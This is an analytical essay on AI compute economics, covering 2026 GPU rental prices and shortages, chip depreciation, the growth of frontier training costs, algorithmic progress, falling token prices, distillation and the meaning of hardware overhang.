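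Buyers also began to pay much more for extra memory. The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H200 holds 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80 and reads it about 40% faster. In early September the H200 rented for 1.4 times as much as an H100, and by late November for 2.3 times as much. This is consistent with inference driving demand, since memory often limits inference speed. But the H200 price jumped 14.7% in the last week of November, so a few deals may have moved it.

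The first signs of easing came in November, when SemiAnalysis's contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10%, International Business Times UK reported. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out chips and wants to rent more, replied that only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, while large blocks with fast networking were becoming much more expensive. According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, SpaceX had reportedly cut its Blackwell price for smaller customers from around $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Brokers interviewed for The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* thought some AI start-ups had committed to too much capacity. Sublet servers would add mainly to the supply of small blocks, which fits Musk's description. It is too early to say the shortage is ending, especially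 as H100, H200 and B200 prices were all still rising in the last week of November.

### Memory, packaging and power

Memory was one of the scarcest supplies in 2026. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, and the servers around them need large amounts of ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of server memory to reach four and five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Manufacturers can shift production towards AI, but this leaves less memory for other buyers, and a new memory factory usually takes two years or more to build and bring to full production. The research firm TrendForce expects supplies to stay tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express.

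Higher memory prices pushed up hardware prices. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell chip for workstations and smaller servers, had a list price of about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025, $13,250 earlier in 2026 and $16,000 after the latest increase. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) cites reports by Bloomberg and The Information that Nvidia had warned large customers that prices would rise 15% to 17% on servers shipping from early 2027. In China, where export controls also limit supply, a B300 system that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

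Higher purchase prices explain only a small part of the rise in rents. Hashrate Index's asking price for a B300 server works out to $68,035 per chip. A 17% increase on that is about $11,600, or 22 cents an hour over six years, while rents on Blackwell chips rose by several dollars an hour. At $10.85 an hour, a B300 rented continuously would earn back its purchase price in under nine months, before running costs. Nvidia's margin was also narrowing. It kept 74.8% of revenue after production costs in the quarter to October, slightly less than in the quarter before, and expected to keep 71% to 72% in the next.

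The indirect effect was probably larger. Early in the year, server makers raised prices by much more than their component costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected returns were no longer high enough. That held back supply just as demand was accelerating. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

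Processor production is also limited. Chip makers must join the processor dies to stacks of memory on a common base, a step known as advanced packaging, and few companies besides Taiwan's TSMC can do it in large volumes. Packaging lines generally take less time to set up than chip factories, so this shortage should be easier to relieve than the memory shortage, provided demand stops exceeding each increase in capacity. TSMC's capacity to make the most advanced processors was also tight in the spring.

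The power shortage will probably take the longest to fix. A large data centre can wait several years for a grid connection, because the utility may first have to build new lines and substations. Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity from gas, but according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*, turbines take five to seven years to build and manufacturers have no free capacity until at least 2030. S&P's research arm estimates that the GPU servers expected to ship by the end of 2030 will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity. SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb is that 100 megawatts supports about 48,000 GB300 chips, so 60 gigawatts would support roughly 29 million.

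When power is scarce, an operator who can choose between chips should generally want the newer one, because it does more arithmetic per watt. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts and an H100 draws 700, but the B200 does roughly 75% more arithmetic per watt. Blockworks argues that, without additional power, there is no point in buying a new chip that draws more of it. That may be right for an old building that can't supply or cool the newer machines. Old chips keep their value in a power shortage mainly because they are already installed where they can run. Musk likewise asked only for GB300s that were already online.

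### How fast chips lose value

In 2025 the short-seller Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by depreciating AI chips over too many years. Depreciating a $26,000 H100 over six years lowers profit by $4,333 a year, while depreciating it over three years lowers profit by $8,667 a year. A company that chooses six years therefore reports a higher profit for the first three. If the chip is then worthless, the company has to write off the remaining $13,000 at once.

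The choice also affects whether renting out chips is profitable. In the cost example above, shortening the chip's life from six years to three raises the break-even rent from just over $1.60 to about $2.50 an hour. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, an owner would roughly break even if the chips lasted six years but lose heavily if they lasted three.

The 2026 prices appear to contradict Burry. In a16z's comparison, every chip rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its rent had fallen in a straight line to zero over six years. a16z has a stake in Ornn, whose data it cites, because a fund it runs led Ornn's first large funding round. Resale prices also held up, with sellers asking 76% of the new price for a refurbished H100 server.

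Prices during a shortage mostly reflect the shortage, so earlier prices are better evidence of how fast chips lose value. Between early 2023 and October 2025, about two and a half years, the midpoint of the price range for one-year H100 contracts fell by 44%. Straight-line depreciation over six years would have predicted a fall of 42%, and over three years, 83%. Customers were also short of chips in early 2023, which probably made the later fall steeper. Judging by contract prices, six years was a reasonable depreciation schedule even before rental prices recovered.

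Owners who relied on short-term rentals fared much worse. Cheah (2024), in *$2 H100s*, described the rental price of an H100 falling from $8 an hour in 2023, when the chips were hard to find, to less than $2 on several resale markets by October 2024. A firm that had bought chips expecting to earn $8 an hour would have felt the loss long before it appeared in any accounting schedule. Burry's argument is strongest for such firms, and a new glut would make it relevant again.

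The A100 has been on the market for six years and customers still rent it, so chips can remain useful for that long. Nobody yet knows how much a six-year-old chip will rent for when newer ones are plentiful. The closest thing to a forecast is an offer from SpaceX. Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price of $6.53 at the time. Part of that gap may be a volume discount. Even $5 is about two and a half times the H200's rental price in early March.

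## Why frontier training runs cost more each year

Frontier training was getting more expensive even when chip rents were falling, because the runs keep growing. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so each year developers use several times as much compute in their largest runs as they did the year before, but the cost of each operation falls by only about a third a year at best.

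### The cost identity

The computing bill for a run is the number of operations divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. If both grow at a steady rate, the same division applies to their yearly growth factors:

growth in training cost = growth in training compute / growth in compute per dollar

Frontier training runs cost more each year because the compute they use grows faster than computing gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At those rates, training costs would grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports. Measured in orders of magnitude, higher spending supplies about three-quarters of the growth in compute, and cheaper computing supplies the rest. If performance per dollar grew at its slower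 long-run rate of 32% a year, costs would have to grow 3.8-fold a year to sustain the same growth in compute.

The identity is exact only if "compute per dollar" means useful operations per dollar the developer pays, so changes in utilisation and rents count too. The biggest developers avoid some of the swings in rents by ordering early. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and usually pays more per unit for the short-term compute it adds when demand exceeds that capacity.

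### Measuring the cost of a run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed early measurement of these costs, found that the cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. It covered 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released.

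Their main method charges a run for the value its hardware loses while the run lasts, plus electricity. It assumes that hardware loses 28% of its value each year as better chips appear:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

In this formula, the value per chip includes its share of the server and the network, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous rate equivalent to losing 28% a year. A chip worth $40,000, including its share of the cluster, costs $1.47 an hour. Depreciating it evenly over six years would give $0.76 an hour, so the method may overstate the cost of the hardware, though it also leaves out buildings, interest and maintenance. On average, the accelerators made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%.

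The second method multiplies chip-hours by historical cloud rental prices. It gives costs about twice as high on average but nearly the same growth, 2.5-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues prefer their first method for the cost of individual runs, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. Both methods use the same estimates of chip-hours, so their agreement on growth is weaker evidence than it seems. Google's TPUs add more uncertainty because Google didn't sell them, and the team had to estimate a cost between the chip's manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the estimated growth to 3.0-fold a year.

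A third method also counts the cost of experiments and research staff, but it covers only OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because they depend on lists of contributors and assumptions about how much each person worked. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors, GPT-4 had 284 and Gemini Ultra had 941.

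The identity can be used to check the 2.4-fold annual growth in cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites a figure that the training compute of the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Dividing 4.2 by 2.4 gives 1.75, so a dollar bought about 75% more training each year, far more than the usual 33% trend in 32-bit speed per dollar. The difference probably comes from the switch to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. A one-off tenfold gain spread over eight years adds another 33% a year, and 1.33 × 1.33 is 1.77, close to the 1.75. The periods don't quite match, so the agreement is partly luck. Without another such gain, the same growth in compute costs more.

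### Bigger clusters and longer runs

The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year between 2019 and 2025 (90% interval 1.8 to 2.1), more slowly than the cost of training runs. The most expensive in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion.

The cost of a run also depends on how long it lasts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites evidence that the largest runs became 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.4 gives 2.7, which is within the interval around Cottier's 2.4. With the lower estimate of 1.2 that Cottier and colleagues use, the product is 2.3. Longer runs can therefore explain the whole gap between 1.9 and 2.4. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also attributes part of the gap to staff costs, which must be a mistake because the 2.4 covers only hardware and energy. Staff costs do count toward the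 full cost of developing a model, and their share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. If their length grew by 40% a year, a typical run would go from three months to 16 months in five years, and better chips and methods would appear before it finished. Once runs stop getting longer, further growth in training compute has to come from larger or better clusters.

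### What recent models cost

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, twenty times as much as the run, because the run used only a small part of the hardware's working life.

Some leading models since then have cost no more than GPT-4. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic told Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a similar amount and that future models would be much bigger. The largest runs, however, became far more expensive. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates about $500 million for xAI's Grok 4 and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. These figures are rough, since the same article uses $200 million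 for most of GPT-4.5's training in an illustration.

| Model | Year | Estimated cost of final run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | $30 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | Tens of millions | Amodei, quoted by Epoch AI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Tens of millions | Anthropic, quoted by Willison |
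| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | $200 million to just under $500 million | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About $500 million | Epoch AI |

GPT-5, also released in 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that if GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. That would have cost about $1.4 billion on H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation.

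OpenAI instead put more compute into post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to carry out tasks. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, a model needed about a tenth of the pre-training to match an older model's performance. Because these methods needed a lot of testing and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, it applied them to a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the reduction in compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

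### Experiments, reinforcement learning and the final run

Before a final run, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models that the company never releases. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. More recent financial data suggests the multiple is larger. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models.

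OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that spent $141 million and $216 million respectively over a year. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without Hailuo 02 and its related models, the share falls to about 12%.

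Company-wide budgets include basic research and abandoned projects, so they can't be directly compared with the cost of developing one model. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a larger share of spending than of computation. But a company has to pay for research to stay at the frontier, so the larger multiple is more useful for such a company. A competitor that already knows which methods work may need to spend much less.

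The split of compute within the final run has changed too. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training was growing tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, so it couldn't grow that fast for long without multiplying the cost of the whole run. Developers rarely publish the split, and reinforcement learning's share of compute in the newest models is uncertain.

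Reinforcement learning also makes each operation more expensive, because the model has to generate many attempts, and this inference uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and much less for reinforcement learning. If utilisation drops from 25% to 10%, an operation costs 2.5 times as much. Moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning can therefore raise the cost of a run even if the number of operations stays the same.

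Total compute budgets have kept growing quickly. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These rates are close to the 3.5-fold growth in training costs, but they include the cost of serving customers.

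Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, and estimates that the company split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. If that split still holds and a tenth of R&D compute goes to final training runs, OpenAI will spend about $2.5 billion on those runs in 2026, spread across several models.

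### The billion-dollar forecasts

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4 and predicted that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. In April 2024, Amodei expected a run costing close to $1 billion that year and runs costing up to $10 billion within the following two years. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimated that GPT-6 would cost $75 billion, assuming that each GPT generation would cost about 30 times as much as the last. It warned that OpenAI might give that name to a smaller model.

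Publicly known runs have so far fallen short of all these figures. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The record was about $400 million, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. If costs had grown 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4, the record would have reached about $740 million by then, and at 3.5-fold a year it would have reached about $2.6 billion. Grok 4 was ahead of the slower trend when it came out in July 2025, but Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in mid-2026. The $75 billion forecast exceeds OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026.

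Epoch AI can estimate costs for only some models, so the most expensive known run may not be the most expensive overall. Anthropic and OpenAI could both easily afford a billion-dollar run, and one may already have taken place. Cost estimates also depend on the price per chip-hour. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly 350 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A total cost of $500 million works out to $1.44 per hour. At the $2.74 that neocloud customers paid in October 2026, the same run would cost about $950 million. The evidence supports strong growth in the cost of the largest runs since GPT-4, but it doesn't show that the 3.5-fold rate has continued for individual runs through 2026.

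### How much room is left for larger runs

A hardware overhang requires chips that a developer could quickly use for a much larger training run. Rising budgets leave less room for an overhang to build up. If compute per dollar grew 49% a year, a developer with a flat budget could afford a run five times as large after four years. Since 2020, developers' largest runs have grown about fivefold every year.

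Existing hardware still leaves some room for larger training runs. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the largest company-owned supercomputers between 2019 and 2025 were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. There was no clear sign that this gap was widening, but it may have widened since, because companies kept building data centres while the growth of training runs slowed. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that one site could complete that many in a month. Twenty such runs, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, would use most of the compute it took to train Grok 4. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

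Developers could also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

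But few of these chips are idle. To make a run ten times larger without new hardware, a developer would have to take chips from its experiments and customers, or outbid other companies for them during a shortage. Even a tenfold jump would equal only about 17 months of growth at the fivefold yearly rate.

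## How the cost of a fixed capability falls

If a frontier training run costs $100 million and frontier costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, its successor a year later costs $350 million. By then, on typical estimates, a competitor could match the original model for about $22 million. Most of that saving comes from better training methods, and a smaller part comes from cheaper chips.

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The term usually covers better training data as well as better algorithms, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead. If new methods need a third as much compute, a developer that keeps its compute constant gets a result that would have taken three times as much with the old methods. Researchers call that larger amount effective compute.

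### Estimating the rate

Most estimates come from records of existing models. For each model, a researcher needs a release date, a capability score and an estimate of training compute. Fitting capability against compute and date shows how much more compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one.

A simple version comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

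C = k ln F + b

Capability can be modelled as C = k ln F + b, where C is a score that combines results from 38 benchmarks, F is training compute, k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, ln F can fall by Δb/k without changing C, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

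The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute than the two earlier generations, so better methods account for more of the overall progress. Llama 3.1 alone gives an estimate of about 20-fold improvement a year, while the older generations give four- or fivefold. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

The widely used threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well models predict text. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14), or fell 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI still listed the rate for pre-training as threefold a year, but with a recalculated interval of 1.5 to 64. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, guessed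 that the rate is about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

Another method tracks the smallest training run that reaches a fixed score. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used it to estimate that the compute needed falls 60-fold per year, halving every two months. This method can produce absurd results because there are so few models at each score. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

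The statistical fits usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fits can't cleanly separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's 2024 estimate. Threefold a year is still a reasonable working figure for pre-training, but nobody has measured it precisely.

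### A few large changes

Ho's 2024 estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and removed later improvements one at a time. The improvements they tested raised efficiency by a factor of less than 10 in total, and they estimated that others in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10.

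Much of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied the amount of compute. These compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the gap kept widening at that rate, switching to an early Transformer recipe would have cut the compute needed 352-fold at the scale of notable models in 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a better split of compute between network size and training data, would have cut it another 3.7-fold. Smaller improvements bring the total reduction to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two large changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

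A single invention can therefore look like a series of new ones, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains, because its advantage can keep growing as developers enlarge their training runs. The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token, becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so it shows no progress.

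This is a problem for anyone using the threefold rate to predict the cost of matching last year's model. That model was already a Transformer, so a competitor can't save compute by making the same switch again. The evidence for such a large effect of scale is thin, though, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP and the team extrapolated the result by about five orders of magnitude.

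Better data also reduces the compute needed for a fixed capability, and these savings continued after the Transformer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with different combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would suggest. The tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and the largest runs used 10^19 FLOP. Careful filtering may help large models less, since they can learn from a wider mix of text. Some model improvements also made large runs stable enough to finish, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

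For models below the frontier, the savings can be measured without extrapolation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, excluding reasoning models. Among major developers, the compute used in the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. By contrast, the best models used nearly 5,000 times as much compute at the end of the period as at the start, and compute explained 80% to 90% of their performance.

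Mertens and colleagues also estimate that methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold between the first and last of their three periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. In their regression, however, the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, so the estimate is weak evidence for a steady annual rate.

### Combining hardware and algorithms

The cost of training to a fixed capability falls by the product of the two improvements. If chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and the compute needed falls threefold, the cost falls 4.47-fold a year:

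cost after t years = starting cost / (1.49 × 3)^t

After three years, a capability that initially cost $100 million costs $100 million / 89, or about $1.1 million. If hardware prices stay flat, the divisor is 3^3 = 27 and the cost is $3.7 million. Chip rents rose in 2026, so a developer renting chips that year could have paid more than in the flat-price case. The table shows the results for other rates of algorithmic progress.

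| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Cost after three years, hardware improving 1.49-fold | Cost after three years, flat hardware prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small models | $7.8 million | $26 million |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, reconstruction | $3.3 million | $11 million |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | $1.1 million | $3.7 million |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | $140,000 | $460,000 |
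| 10-fold | Epoch AI, with post-training | $30,000 | $100,000 |

The rate in the last row is hard to believe for a model trained from scratch. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, and at that rate, matching it three years later would have cost about $12,000. The rates below threefold come from small experiments or a long extrapolation, so they may be too low for large runs. All these figures cover only the final training run, not staff or experiments.

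### The price per token

Users benefit from the same improvements when a smaller network matches an older, larger one, because each token then takes fewer operations. In 2025 Epoch AI measured how quickly this lowers prices by tracking the price of the cheapest non-reasoning model that reached a given benchmark score. One such score was GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The cheapest model at that level was GPT-4 itself in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens, and Phi 4 in December 2024, at $0.12. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27-fold a year, while a line fitted through the models in between gives 40-fold. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

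Later estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 onwards and measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark, which depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on science and mathematics benchmarks. On a software-engineering benchmark, the data was too sparse to establish that the cost fell at all.

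The team then tried to isolate algorithmic progress. It looked only at open-weight models, which any company can serve, so competition should keep margins thin. After dividing out hardware improvements, it found that the cost of running models still fell about threefold a year. This matches Ho's 2024 estimate partly by luck, since that estimate concerns the compute used to train models.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fell by only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. These rates probably understate the fall for a fixed capability, because they track market tiers, and the models in a tier usually improve over time.

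How fast the cost falls also depends on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A new capability is expensive while only a few large models have it, and its price drops quickly once competitors catch up and developers build smaller models that match it. When small models already have a capability, its cost has less room to fall, and further savings depend more on hardware.

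Developers also work harder on some skills than others. Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods improved 11-fold on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. Some of the most extreme rates come from short trends. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond fell from $6.00 to 18 cents in under eight months. That is about 260-fold a year, but Epoch AI based the trend on only four models.

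A user's bill can still rise, because it depends on how much the model writes:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

If the token price falls fivefold but an AI agent uses 20 times as many tokens per task, each task costs four times as much. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents may call a model hundreds of times. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. For some models, a single run of a software-engineering benchmark cost thousands of dollars.

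Models also need fewer tokens than before to reach the same level of performance. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports an Epoch AI comparison on university-level mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort used 43 million tokens to score about 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with 5 million. Rising bills therefore come mainly from people giving models more and harder work, or paying for better answers.

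### The access and performance effects

Falling costs help small developers, but they also help the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the two in one model. Performance depends on how much a developer invests, how much compute that money buys and how well its algorithms use the compute:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

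Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance effect is that the same investment buys a better model, so the largest investors can reach capabilities that nobody had before.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that all developers benefit equally from improvements and that they can use only models they train themselves. Developers with smaller budgets then reach each capability later, but never overtake those with larger budgets. If the cost of a fixed capability falls 4.47-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches it about 18 months after the leader, and one with a hundredth about three years after. If the capability is dangerous, for example because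 it helps to design biological weapons, this delay leaves time to prepare defences before many more people can train such a model.

In practice the leaders' budgets grow. If a leader's training spending rises 3.5-fold a year and a smaller developer's stays flat, the smaller developer falls about five and a half months further behind each year, even though its models keep improving. Mertens and colleagues also found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in how much they get from their compute, mostly at smaller scales. If the largest efficiency gains appear only at large scale, the leaders benefit from them most, on top of any advantage in getting chips.

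A performance ceiling has the opposite effect. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from spending more, and everyone else can catch up. The leader may still keep its customers if switching is difficult. In a contest such as financial trading, even a very small advantage can be worth a lot.

### Open-weight models and distillation

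Releasing a model's weights removes the training cost for everyone else. A company that could never afford to train the model can download it and pay only for inference. How quickly this spreads a capability depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite 2024 work that puts the lag at a few months.

That is a short lag for developers with much less compute. At the growth rates above, a leader's effective compute grows nearly 16-fold a year, so a developer with a tenth as much should be about ten months behind. To be only six months behind, it would need about a quarter as much. Open-weight developers must therefore have had more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, used it better, or borrowed from the leaders' models. Benchmark scores may also make the lag look shorter than it is, since developers can train specifically for the tests.

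Developers can build on a leader's work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also thinks distillation may help explain how the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, though it notes that distillation isn't the whole explanation for Chinese developers catching up.

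Distillation makes algorithmic progress look faster than it is, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. The 50-fold saving that Mertens and colleagues found ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The total leaves out the compute used to train that original. Distillation can't explain all the measured progress, though, since Ho's sixfold estimate excludes models known to be distilled.

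In Pilz and colleagues' model, distillation strengthens the access effect without adding much to the performance effect. It can make an existing capability far cheaper to copy, but it doesn't by itself let a developer surpass the best available teacher model. Leaders also use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A follower that relies on distillation needs continued access to a leader's outputs. Without them, its costs would rise back towards those of training from scratch.

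## What "hardware overhang" means

People use "hardware overhang" or "compute overhang" for several situations in which existing computing power could produce much more AI capability than it does now. The situations differ in what would produce the extra capability. It could be the discovery of a method that needs less compute, which would let existing chips do more. It could also be a decision to train on a larger scale, or a finished system that anyone with the chips can copy.

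### Three kinds of overhang

A running overhang exists when there is enough hardware to run very many copies of a powerful system as soon as someone builds it. The clearest definition is in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018). The hardware doesn't have to be idle beforehand, because its owners can divert it from other work. The size of the overhang is a number of copies:

copies = compute available to run the system / compute that one copy needs

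AI Impacts describes the opposite case, in which the software is developed before the hardware to run it becomes cheap. The first powerful systems are then very expensive and stay rare for a while.

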